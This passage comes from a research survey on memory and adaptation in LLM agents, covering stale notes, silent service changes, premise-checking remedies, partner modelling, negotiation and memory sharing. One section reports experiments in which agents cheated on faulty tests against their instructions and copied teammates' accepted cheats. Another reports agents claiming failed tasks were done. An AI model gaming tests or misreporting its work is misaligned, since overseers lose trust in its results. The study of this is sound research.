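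The experiments avoid most of this risk. WebArena uses self-hosted copies of websites, so an agent that tries every button does no lasting harm. On a live site, an agent told to try new actions would eventually place an order or delete a project. The text games do contain fatal mistakes, but the game restarts after each one, so EvoTest's agent can learn from losing. Li and colleagues needed people to step in when objects fell off the table or broke. Continual Harness works without restarts, but ruining a game of Pokémon does little harm. Its rollback can restore the agent's earlier notes, but not the state of the game.

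ARC-AGI-3's scoring discourages reckless exploration to some extent. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that an agent that takes fewer actions also runs into fewer hazards. But the score counts every action equally, whether it is harmless or dangerous. An agent trained to explore in as few actions as possible might choose the most informative action available, which in a shop's order system could well be issuing a real refund.

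An operator can reduce the danger by letting the agent explore a test copy of the system, or by letting it only read information until a person approves other actions. The shop's agent could safely discover the "L-" prefix this way, because looking up an order changes nothing. To learn whether a refund can be cancelled, it would need a test copy that handles payments as the real system does.

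## Noticing that a familiar environment has changed

Suppose the furniture shop moves its old orders into the new database, where they keep their plain numbers and the prefix "L-" now marks lighting orders. A customer asks for a refund on a chair from February, order 1042. The agent follows its note, adds the prefix, and refunds order "L-1042", which is another customer's lamp. The note causes this mistake because it leads the agent to skip the search for 1042, which would have found the chair and revealed the change.

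### Announced, visible and silent changes

Some changes are announced to the agent in text, such as a release note or a message from the operator. Others cause an error. If no order in the new database began with "L-", the lookup would return "not found", and the agent would at least know that something was wrong. After a silent change, the interface looks the same and the call succeeds, but the result is wrong. An agent faces the same problem when users change their minds without saying so.

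Real services often fail silently even when nothing has changed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent deliberately faulty requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" but none for "vice_president", with no error message. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 records. All 111 faulty requests produced an error when the service declared its rules in a form software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when it only described them in prose. Language models working with such services noticed the failure 12% of the time.

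The researchers reached these services through Monid, where some of them work, and Monid's selection of services may not be typical. They also didn't study changes over time. But if an update makes a stored call faulty, that call is like any other faulty request, so an agent that repeats it may get no warning.

### Experienced agents stop looking

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check that what they know still applies before they reuse it. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other, and priority 1 in the task list meant most urgent in one version and least urgent in the other. Agents in two groups completed one task and then received a similar one, either on the same version or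 on the other. A third group started with no experience.

The services accepted outdated calls and returned the same response as for correct ones. An event created with the old field name had no participants. At any point, the agent could search the current documentation or read back what the service had stored.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
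| Explains fields and values | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives only the range of a value | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The upper figure of 49% comes from runs in which the tool definition shown to the agent listed the new field. Agents without experience always searched the documentation when they needed it to find the field names, and did so in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Experienced agents searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One experienced agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. With the fuller documentation, agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

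More experience made this worse, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents lost 20 to 30 points when they had outdated experience as notes or scripts, and 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, though Xu and colleagues did not test why. The agents that replayed old attempts at database tasks skipped their test queries in much the same way.

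Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when included with the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the agent's standing instructions. The instruction also didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Asking the agent to read back the stored result raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% when the answer was missing, but more than doubled the usual number of model calls.

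One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every result without being prompted and nearly always recovered, so the failure is avoidable. It may be rarer in the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the test did not include.

In many memory experiments, researchers write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by reading back the result. The loss from outdated experience shrank from 54 points to 11, because the agents copied this check along with the call. With a hand-written history that lacked the check, success was 58%, still higher than the 46% after the agent's own task. Experiments with hand-written histories may therefore miss most of the damage. The result also suggests a simple remedy, which is to save the check in the memory store as a step of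 the procedure.

### Measuring the damage

An app's data can change while all its fields and buttons stay the same. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies this with StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps. In one example, a user asks the agent to repay a friend and gives the friend's phone number. The agent finds the payment account linked to that number, sends the money and remembers the account. Later the number passes to someone else, and nobody tells the agent.

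The agent attempts each task six times. The apps return to their starting state after every attempt, so payments from earlier attempts don't interfere, but the agent keeps its memory. In the changed version of a task, the data that determine the right answer change before the fourth attempt. In the stable version, they never change. The table shows success rates on the 700 tasks in the main comparison.

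| Agent and version | Attempts 1–3 | Attempts 4–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory, stable | 0.786 | 0.834 | +0.048 |
| Retrieval memory, changed | 0.784 | 0.184 | −0.600 |
| No memory, stable | 0.730 | 0.724 | −0.006 |
| No memory, changed | 0.722 | 0.689 | −0.033 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall from 0.834 to 0.184, compares the last three attempts in the two versions. Its main measure is the difference in differences, which subtracts the trend in the stable version from the trend in the changed one:

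(0.184 − 0.784) − (0.834 − 0.786) = −0.648

The agent with memory would have improved by about five points if nothing had changed, so the change hurt its score by more than the 60 points it lost. The same calculation gives about −0.03 for the agent without memory. The new data therefore made the tasks only slightly harder, and nearly all of the loss came from memory.

When the agent had solved a question before the change, it gave the old answer afterwards in all 1,260 attempts. On tasks that required an action, such as a payment or a text message, it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, while the agent without memory did so once. But it completed more of these tasks correctly, 43% against 37%, because its notes helped wherever they still applied. An operator who tracked only the completion rate would conclude that the memory was working well.

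Repeating the same request six times makes the old note easy to find, but the result was similar when Ren and Zhang put the notes from 56 tasks into one store and reworded the requests. Success was 0.917 in the stable version and 0.256 in the changed one.

### Storing the reasons with the note

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each note with its premises, the facts about the environment that made it true. For the repayment, the premises are that the phone number leads to a particular contact and that this contact has a particular payment address. Each premise consists of a read-only query f and the value v that it returned when the agent wrote the note. Before the agent reuses the note, ordinary code runs the queries again and accepts the note only if

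f₁(now) = v₁, f₂(now) = v₂, and so on for every premise.

If any value differs, the agent solves the task from scratch. The furniture shop could store its prefix note with one lookup that had confirmed it, such as "L-0877" returning a table bought in January. After the move, the same lookup would return a different order or none, so the agent would not use the note.

With these checks, the agent's success rate after the change was 0.706, slightly above the 0.689 without memory, and it acted on only one wrong target. On the first attempt after the change, the checks rejected all 537 outdated notes. In 3,271 checks after unrelated data had changed, they rejected no good notes. Each success after the change used about a quarter fewer resources than without memory, by a measure that combines model calls, tokens and app calls. But in the stable version, the agent scored 0.807, a little below the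 0.834 for blind reuse.

The people who wrote these checks for each family of tasks had also designed the changes, which gave the checks an advantage. In a harder test, a model had to write its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks. It wrote usable checks for 54 and caught 34 of 37 outdated notes. The success rate after the change was 0.559, compared with 0.552 without memory and 0.368 when reusing notes without checking them. Self-written checks therefore prevented most of the harm and saved computation, but success was barely higher than without memory.

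A check can also be too narrow. The hand-written check that confirms a user's most-played song covers only the play counts of the top three and whether the list still contains the same songs. In 18 tests where a lower-ranked item jumped to the top, such checks missed every change. Checking every item caught all 18 but took about 28 calls instead of nine. If an answer depends on hundreds of records, rechecking them all may take as much work as solving the task again.

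GitHub's Copilot coding agents already use a similar method. According to GitHub (2026), each stored fact about a codebase cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines before relying on the fact. If they contradict it, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version. GitHub tested this by planting false memories and reports that the agents consistently caught them, but doesn't say how many it planted. In a trial, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but GitHub did not report a trial of memory without the check, so the results don't show how much the check contributed.

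GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) goes too far in promising that Copilot never uses stale context, since a change in a file that a stored note doesn't cite could also make the note wrong. Checking notes against the files they cite suits code because the evidence is in the repository. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent has to judge for itself whether a user's stored preference still applies, because there is nothing comparable to look up.

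### Waiting for a contradiction

An agent can also keep using a note until experience contradicts it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on changed facts that Bronsdon cited. The system worked through 160 tasks in four stages, and in the third stage the tool that used to work for a task no longer did. The success rate in that stage was 0.210 with a memory that only grew, compared with 0.309 with no memory.

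This test used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose each action from what the memory supplied, so that chance variation in a model's output would not affect the comparison. The figures show what happens when an agent reliably follows its notes, but not how often a language model would do so. StaleWorld is better evidence of how often a language model follows its notes.

Replacing the old record with the newest one also scored 0.210. In this test the rule stored only successes, so the outdated record stayed in place until the system succeeded in another way by chance. The same rule scored 0.890, against 0.583 for keeping everything, in a different test where the system read the new facts directly and a language model answered questions about them. The rule works well when the agent is given the new fact, but not when the agent has to discover it.

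TEPA groups lessons by subject and counts how often later evidence supports (s) or contradicts (f) each one. It estimates the chance that a lesson still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retires the lesson if q drops below 0.3 after at least five observations. By this rule alone, a lesson with 20 successes would survive 48 failures. TEPA therefore also retires a lesson if its recent success rate is below 0.34. Retired lessons go into an archive, and can return if new evidence supports them.

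In the third stage TEPA scored 0.950, and most of its errors came in the first few tasks after the change. An operator can accept a few errors per change if they only stop files from opening, but not if they send payments to strangers. TEPA also has to recognise when two pieces of evidence concern the same subject, and its score dropped to 0.777 when it got this wrong 20% of the time. In a separate test with changing user preferences, it did no better overall than having no memory.

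### Testing a memory on purpose

*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) compares an agent's memories with new observations and tests the doubtful ones. The system stores each situation, the agent's action and the outcome. After each action, it looks up earlier outcomes of the same action in the same situation. If the new outcome is rare or absent among them several times in a row, the system repeats the action and replaces the old records with the new results.

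One repetition is enough if the action always has the same result. With random outcomes, the system may need many more. To estimate the probabilities of K possible outcomes to within a total error of d, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / d²

repetitions. For two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this comes to 220. Hardly any real task would allow that, so Yin and Du start with a few repetitions and add more only if the results remain inconsistent.

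In one experiment, clicking "Buy Now" in a simulated shop opened an advertisement with several buttons, only one of which led back to the purchase. The correct button changed twice. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 85% to zero after the first change and stayed there. With GLOVE, its success rate was 85% after the first change and 95% after the second. GLOVE can also detect changes that aren't visible on the screen if feedback reveals them. When two goals in a grid game swapped values, GPT-4o scored 97.5 with GLOVE and 50 with retrieval alone, but Qwen3-30B scored 50 with either method. No agent could learn from experience about a change that affects neither outcomes nor feedback.

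Another version of the grid game shows why an agent may have to retest what it avoids. After the first change to the map, moving down from a certain square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. After the second change, the move was safe again, but an agent using the newest-wins rule never made it in 381 actions and so never learned this. That agent won 16 of 20 games after the first change and none after the second. GLOVE, which retested the suspect record, won 16 after the first change and 15 after the second. When both had the same total number of moves, including GLOVE's tests, GLOVE won 31 games and the other agent won 16. The "AVOID" warnings that the banking agent wrote after its failures could persist in the same way, since an agent that obeys a warning gets no evidence against it.

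Testing takes extra actions. In the simulated shop, an agent with GLOVE needed almost no extra interactions before the environment changed. It needed twice as many as the same agent without GLOVE after the first change, and three times as many after the second. If repeating an action would be unsafe, GLOVE can hide the doubtful memory and wait for similar situations to arise. In the grid game, this delayed recovery by six episodes after one change and nine after the other.

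### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | Detects | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nothing; it removes every old note | Changes before the note expires | Relearning notes that were still right |
| Newest wins | New facts that the agent happens to observe | Changes in anything it avoids | Very little |
| Deletion after failure | Changes that lead to a known failure | Errors that look like successes | At least one failure per change |
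| Rechecking premises | Changes in the facts it checks | Changes in other facts | A few read-only calls before each use |
| Reading back the result | Errors visible in the stored result | Harm that the agent can't reverse | About twice as many model calls |
| Active probing | Changed outcomes, including those of avoided actions | Changes with no observable effect | Repeated actions, which must be safe |

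Ren and Zhang compared several of these methods on 49 tasks with ten attempts each. Changes came at times the agent couldn't predict, and some were harmless while others altered the right answer. The version of premise checking they tested also showed the model which premise had failed, and reran saved code when all the premises still held.

| Rule | Success after harmful changes | Model calls per attempt during harmless changes | Overall cost per success |
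|---|---|---|---|
| Always reuse | 0.120 | 2.97 | 88.2 |
| Expire after two attempts | 0.696 | 7.05 | 112.9 |
| Expire after four attempts | 0.658 | 4.87 | 91.3 |
| Delete after a failure | 0.701 | 2.98 | 75.6 |
| Recheck premises | 0.891 | 0.94 | 58.9 |

Expiry performs poorly because a note's age is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A short limit discards many good notes, and a longer one keeps bad notes in use. Deletion after failure looks better than it should, because the system in the experiment received a signal after every failure. In deployment, an agent that refunds the wrong customer usually records the task as a success.

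Expiry is still useful for clearing out unused notes. Copilot deletes an unused memory after 28 days, but may restart that period each time it checks and uses one. For the furniture shop, it would make sense to recheck the prefix note before each refund and read back the customer's name before paying. Active probing would suit only order lookups.

### How realistic are these changes?

In the changed version of StaleWorld, every relevant note becomes wrong. In a real company most notes probably stay right from one week to the next, and a memory that is disastrous when all of its notes are outdated may still be worthwhile when few are. The results allow a rough estimate. If a share p of the notes an agent uses is outdated, and the rates from attempts 4 to 6 apply, the expected success rates are

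- 0.834 − 0.650p with blind reuse
- 0.724 − 0.035p without memory
- 0.807 − 0.101p with premise checks

Blind reuse then beats having no memory when fewer than about 18% of the notes are outdated, and beats premise checks when fewer than about 5% are. These thresholds are based only on how often the agent succeeds. If a mistake could send money to the wrong person, checking would be worthwhile even if a much smaller share of the notes were outdated.

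The individual changes are fairly plausible. Xu and colleagues point out that the task manager Todoist and two connectors for it differ on whether priority 1 or 4 is the most urgent. But their services changed one detail at a time. Real updates often change several things at once, and some of those changes produce errors that would alert the agent. A real service's documentation may also be out of date, which would make a change harder to understand. The grid game and the TEPA test are less realistic because they completely reverse earlier facts, which is close to the worst case for a memory. *Continual Learning Bench* includes a database migration partway through a run, which is closer to what a company would do.

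None of these experiments measured how often stored notes go out of date in ordinary use. An operator who stores each note's premises with it could find out by counting how many of them fail when checked.

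## Adapting to other agents and learning from them

The furniture shop's agent can't look up another agent's strategy the way it can recheck a note about the order database. Suppose the shop buys its lamps from a supplier whose sales agent haggles over the price. The shop's agent sees the offers and messages, but not the lowest price the supplier would accept or how urgently the supplier needs to sell. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, the agent has to infer both as it negotiates, along with whether the other side's stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

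An agent can also save work by reading other agents' notes or copying what they did. This is useful if those agents learned the right thing.

### Working out what a partner is doing

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), and Stone and colleagues later defined it formally. Because all the teammates share a goal, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) treats the problem largely as a matter of quickly inferring what a new teammate is like. The usual test is Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and have to divide the work.

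Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, use Bayes' rule to track a partner in this kind of game. Let b(ψ) be the probability that the partner is currently carrying out skill ψ, such as chopping. After the partner takes action a, the agent computes

new b(ψ) = b(ψ) · P(a | ψ) / Σ b(ψ′) · P(a | ψ′)

where the sum runs over all the possible skills.

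Suppose the only skills are chopping and washing, and the partner has already chopped three times and washed once. The system adds one to each count so that no skill starts at zero, which gives probabilities of 4/6 for chopping and 2/6 for washing. The partner then steps towards the sink. Say the partner would do this with probability 0.2 if chopping and 0.8 if washing.

| | Chopping | Washing |
|---|---|---|
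| Before the step | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| After one step towards the sink | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After a second step | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The real system estimates P(a | ψ) from what the agent itself would do when carrying out that skill, so it could misread a partner who does the same job differently.

Ordinary code does this tracking, and a frozen language model chooses the agent's own skill. Before each update, the code checks how well the old estimate predicted the partner's action. If a stable and confident estimate predicted it badly, the code interrupts the agent and has the language model choose a skill again.

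These interruptions matter because an agent can know what its partner is doing and still get in the way. Goel and colleagues compared their agent with ProAgent, a similar agent that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. In the most open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill about equally often (79% and 78%). But even when ProAgent's estimate was right, it chose or continued an unhelpful skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent.

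With one group of partners, the agent's average reward was 1,080 without the estimate, 1,190 when the estimate only appeared in the prompt, 1,405 when it only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 when it did both. As with user corrections, a mechanism that acted on the information helped more than the same information given as text. Replanning every ten steps gave almost as high a reward, 1,490, but required 43 replans per game instead of two.

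The rewards varied a lot between games, with standard deviations of over 400 in this group, and in one of the nine settings the agent that ignored the estimate did best. The tracking improved the language agent, but agents trained for the game by reinforcement learning still scored higher in seven of the nine settings.

A language model can also infer a partner's type itself. In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), the model does this from a short record of the partner's behaviour. The agent adapted better when it also retrieved examples of earlier partners.

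### Knowing the other side and still losing

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one side received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. A good negotiator would use it to trade terms that matter little to them for valuable ones.

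The models understood the summary, and they identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it. The seller mostly used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer. Final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued. Requiring the agents to plan each offer as an explicit trade made individual turns look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

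Part of the problem may be that models don't fully act on what they represent internally. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal states of open-weight models. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. Playing optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, although putting those beliefs in the prompt did not reliably help. But the beliefs gave too much weight to the first and most recent moves, and over long games they drifted away from what Bayes' rule would imply.

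Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found nearly the opposite weakness. GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs that tried to predict its choices. When it had to estimate what the program expected it to do, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers gave it the program's actual expectation, it did so in 96.3%. Its estimates were less accurate than always giving the same number would have been.

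The difference probably comes from the tasks. In hide-and-seek, it is difficult to work out what a learning opponent expects, but a player who can predict the opponent only has to match or avoid one choice. In the car negotiation, the other side's priorities were given, and the hard part was turning them into a plan over many turns. A test that measures only the final score can't show whether an agent is bad at predicting its opponent or at planning. Xie and colleagues also warn that better play doesn't prove an agent is modelling its opponent, since a simple rule about past moves can earn the same payoff.

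### When the other agent is adapting too

Unlike a database, another agent may change its strategy in response to what the first agent does, so evidence about its behavior can be out of date by the time the first agent acts on it.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kitchen where two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. If one starts on the potato salad and the other on the lettuce salad, each may notice the mismatch and switch to the other's choice. They would then be mismatched again, and could keep switching indefinitely. Either cook would have succeeded with a partner who never adapted. Training two adaptive agents together can solve this, but they often develop private conventions that no one else understands.

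Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Their own approach limits how partners adapt. They first train partners that adapt to fixed agents, then freeze those partners and train the final agent with them. The final agent learned when to wait and when to take the initiative, and it did better than existing methods with unfamiliar adaptive partners and in a study with 25 people. Its weights don't change after deployment, but it adapts during play by using an internal summary of the interaction so far.

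Opponents can also exploit an agent's willingness to adapt. If the shop's agent raises its offer whenever the supplier stalls, the supplier's agent can learn to stall. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents which learn in context to give the best response to whoever they meet are vulnerable to such extortion. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

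Language models seem to have trouble with opponents who adapt to them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to how people and models play a repeated game. The best-fitting programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 tracked more complex patterns in the opponent's moves than the one for humans, which probably explains why these models won more often. But none of the programs accounted for the opponent also tracking the player's moves, and both people and models had limited success against bots that adapted to exploit them.

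Giving a model its history is often not enough to make it adapt. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain over an item 20 times, with all their past negotiations in the context. They tried 49 pairings of negotiating styles, such as "cunning" and "fairness valuing", and in most of them the agent earned about as much at the end as at the beginning. No style was best against every opponent, so the agent couldn't have picked the best one in advance.

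Their remedy uses more computation for each offer:

1. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes an offer for each.
2. A second model reads the past negotiations and plays the part of the opponent.
3. The system simulates the rest of the negotiation for each offer.
4. The agent makes the offer that led to the best simulated result.

With this method, agents improved over repeated negotiations without changes to their weights and beat opponents that used other methods of adapting. Having one model generate all the simulations in a single chain of reasoning was usually less effective.

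The method borrows from fictitious play, in which a player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. In simple games, a randomised version guarantees a limit on regret, the difference between what the player earned and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponent moves. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero even if the opponent keeps changing. But the calculation takes the opponent's moves as given. If the shop's agent had held firm from the start, the supplier might have made different offers, and the guarantee does not cover the deals the agent could have reached that way.

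### Borrowing another agent's memory

An operator who runs several models would like each to benefit from what the others have learned. Tablan and colleagues tested whether this is possible with the banking agents that learned from verified solutions. They gave each model read-only access to a frozen memory store that the other had built.

| Model | No memory | Own memory, while building it | Other model's finished memory |
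|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models beat their baselines, Mistral by 0.224 (95% interval 0.160 to 0.289) and Sonnet by 0.066 (0.018 to 0.119). Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. That comparison favours Sonnet's notes because they were complete from the start, but even in the final round, Mistral succeeded only 24% of the time with its own notes.

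Mistral gained more mainly because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, while Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet never did. On these tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts when given the other's notes. For Sonnet that is nine successes in 28 attempts, too few to show that transfer works equally well in both directions. The experiment shows that one model can benefit from another's notes, but not that the notes help with new tasks, because they came from the same 97 tasks used for testing.

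Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MemCollab* that using another model's memory can make a model perform worse. They built memories from practice problems in mathematics and programming, then tested small models on different problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. In the last column, the memory came from comparing the small model's attempts with those of the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

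| Model and test | No memory | Own memory | Memory from Qwen2.5-32B | Memory from comparing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.4 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP | 47.9 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 42.7 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 73.0 | 63.2 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
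| Llama-3-8B, MBPP | 37.0 | 47.1 | 35.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 48.8 |

In five of the eight rows, the smaller model did worse with the larger model's memory than with no memory. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's notes mix knowledge about the task with its own problem-solving habits, which may not suit another model. Using another model's memory can't be the only problem, though, since Llama's own memory also lowered its score on GSM8K.

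Their solution is to have both models attempt the same problem and compare a good attempt with a worse one. A model then writes down what the good attempt got right and the other got wrong, as a rule of the form "enforce this, avoid that". Each rule is labelled with the type of problem and the two models involved, so that an agent retrieves only rules that came from a comparison with its own work. Much of the benefit may come from comparing attempts, whichever model made them. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.3% with rules from comparing its own attempts, almost as high as with the larger model's help. But on MATH500 that approach reached only 58.4%, so the second model made a real difference there.

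The content of the notes may explain why the two experiments had different results. The banking agents lacked facts, such as which card to offer a certain kind of customer, and those are equally true for every model. The notes on mathematics and programming gave advice on how to reason, which is more likely to depend on the model using it. The banking rules also came from verified solutions, and software checked that they included the critical values. The models reading the notes differed too. Mistral Large and Sonnet are far more capable than a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in the ARC puzzle experiments a small model gained almost nothing from a stronger model's notes until both received expert advice. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so an operator should compare each model's results with and without a borrowed store of notes before relying on it.

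### Learning to cheat from teammates

Agents can also learn from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, to test whether agents learn reward hacking this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

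Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round when working in teams, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

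That gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would have seen more cheats. The effect was still very large in a controlled version with planted records, where 44% of Luna agents cheated when the record held no cheat and 96% did when it held one accepted cheat. Two other models also cheated more after seeing the accepted cheat: GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

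A cheat labeled "accepted" in the record shows other agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed, and both seem to matter. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label had an effect, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. The "accepted" label is the same kind of wrong verdict that can mislead a single agent's memory, but every teammate sees it.

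Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when agents stayed in the same conversation. There, the second problem came with an empty record, and 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The notes may have left out the cheat or the fact that it had been accepted, but the experiment doesn't show which.

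Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in deployed teams.

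Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the shared record already labeled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that yet.

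## How well adaptation carries over to new tasks

Many of the agents described so far learned from a task and then attempted the same task again, or a very similar one. The furniture shop needs its agent to use what it learns from this month's customers to serve next month's better, some of whom will have problems the agent has never seen.

### Four claims that need different tests

Developers who report that an agent "improves with experience" may mean any of four things.

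| Claim | At the furniture shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It does the same task better | It refunds the same lamp faster on a second try | Compare with fresh attempts at that task in the same total time |
| It does related tasks better in one environment | Having refunded a lamp, it refunds a chair faster | Apply the score-then-update rule and compare with a stateless baseline |
| It transfers to a new environment or domain | Its refund experience helps at another company with other software | Compare first attempts there with and without the earlier experience |
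| It retains what it learned after a change | After a month of delivery questions, it still knows how to find old orders | Return to the earlier tasks and compare with both the old score and the baseline |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* similarly distinguishes between a new domain and data that drifts while the task stays the same. StaleWorld tested a harder kind of change, in which the agent's old knowledge becomes false.

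A rising score alone doesn't establish any of these claims. Later tasks may be easier, as the delivery question was at the shop. Luck can also produce a rising curve on a single task if the curve shows the best result so far, which can never fall. An agent that learns nothing and has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts.

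How well an agent appears to adapt can depend on whether it is tested on repeated trials or on first attempts at something new. *CLIN* (2023), an early agent, kept its model frozen and wrote lessons from its experience in a simulated science laboratory. On repeated trials of the same task, it beat Reflexion by 23 points. Its earlier experience raised first-attempt scores by only 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. Further memory updates added 17 points in new environments and 7 on new tasks, but those gains mostly reflect learning from repeated attempts rather than transfer.

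### One long run or six short ones

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests the first claim on very long tasks. It has 134 of them, including software projects, scientific analyses and games, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours while a hidden judge scores what they submit. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β controls how steeply it rises. The fit is remarkably good (R² = 0.998), but a good fit can't distinguish learning from repeated luck.

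The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so the agent gained something from working continuously that repeated sampling could not provide.

Some of those 6.9 points may come from the continuous agent keeping its files, which meant it did not have to rewrite a program it had built in the first two hours. A third condition, with the files but without the history, would have shown how much the agent learned from the judge's feedback. The experiment concerns only learning within a task, since nothing carried over to the next one.

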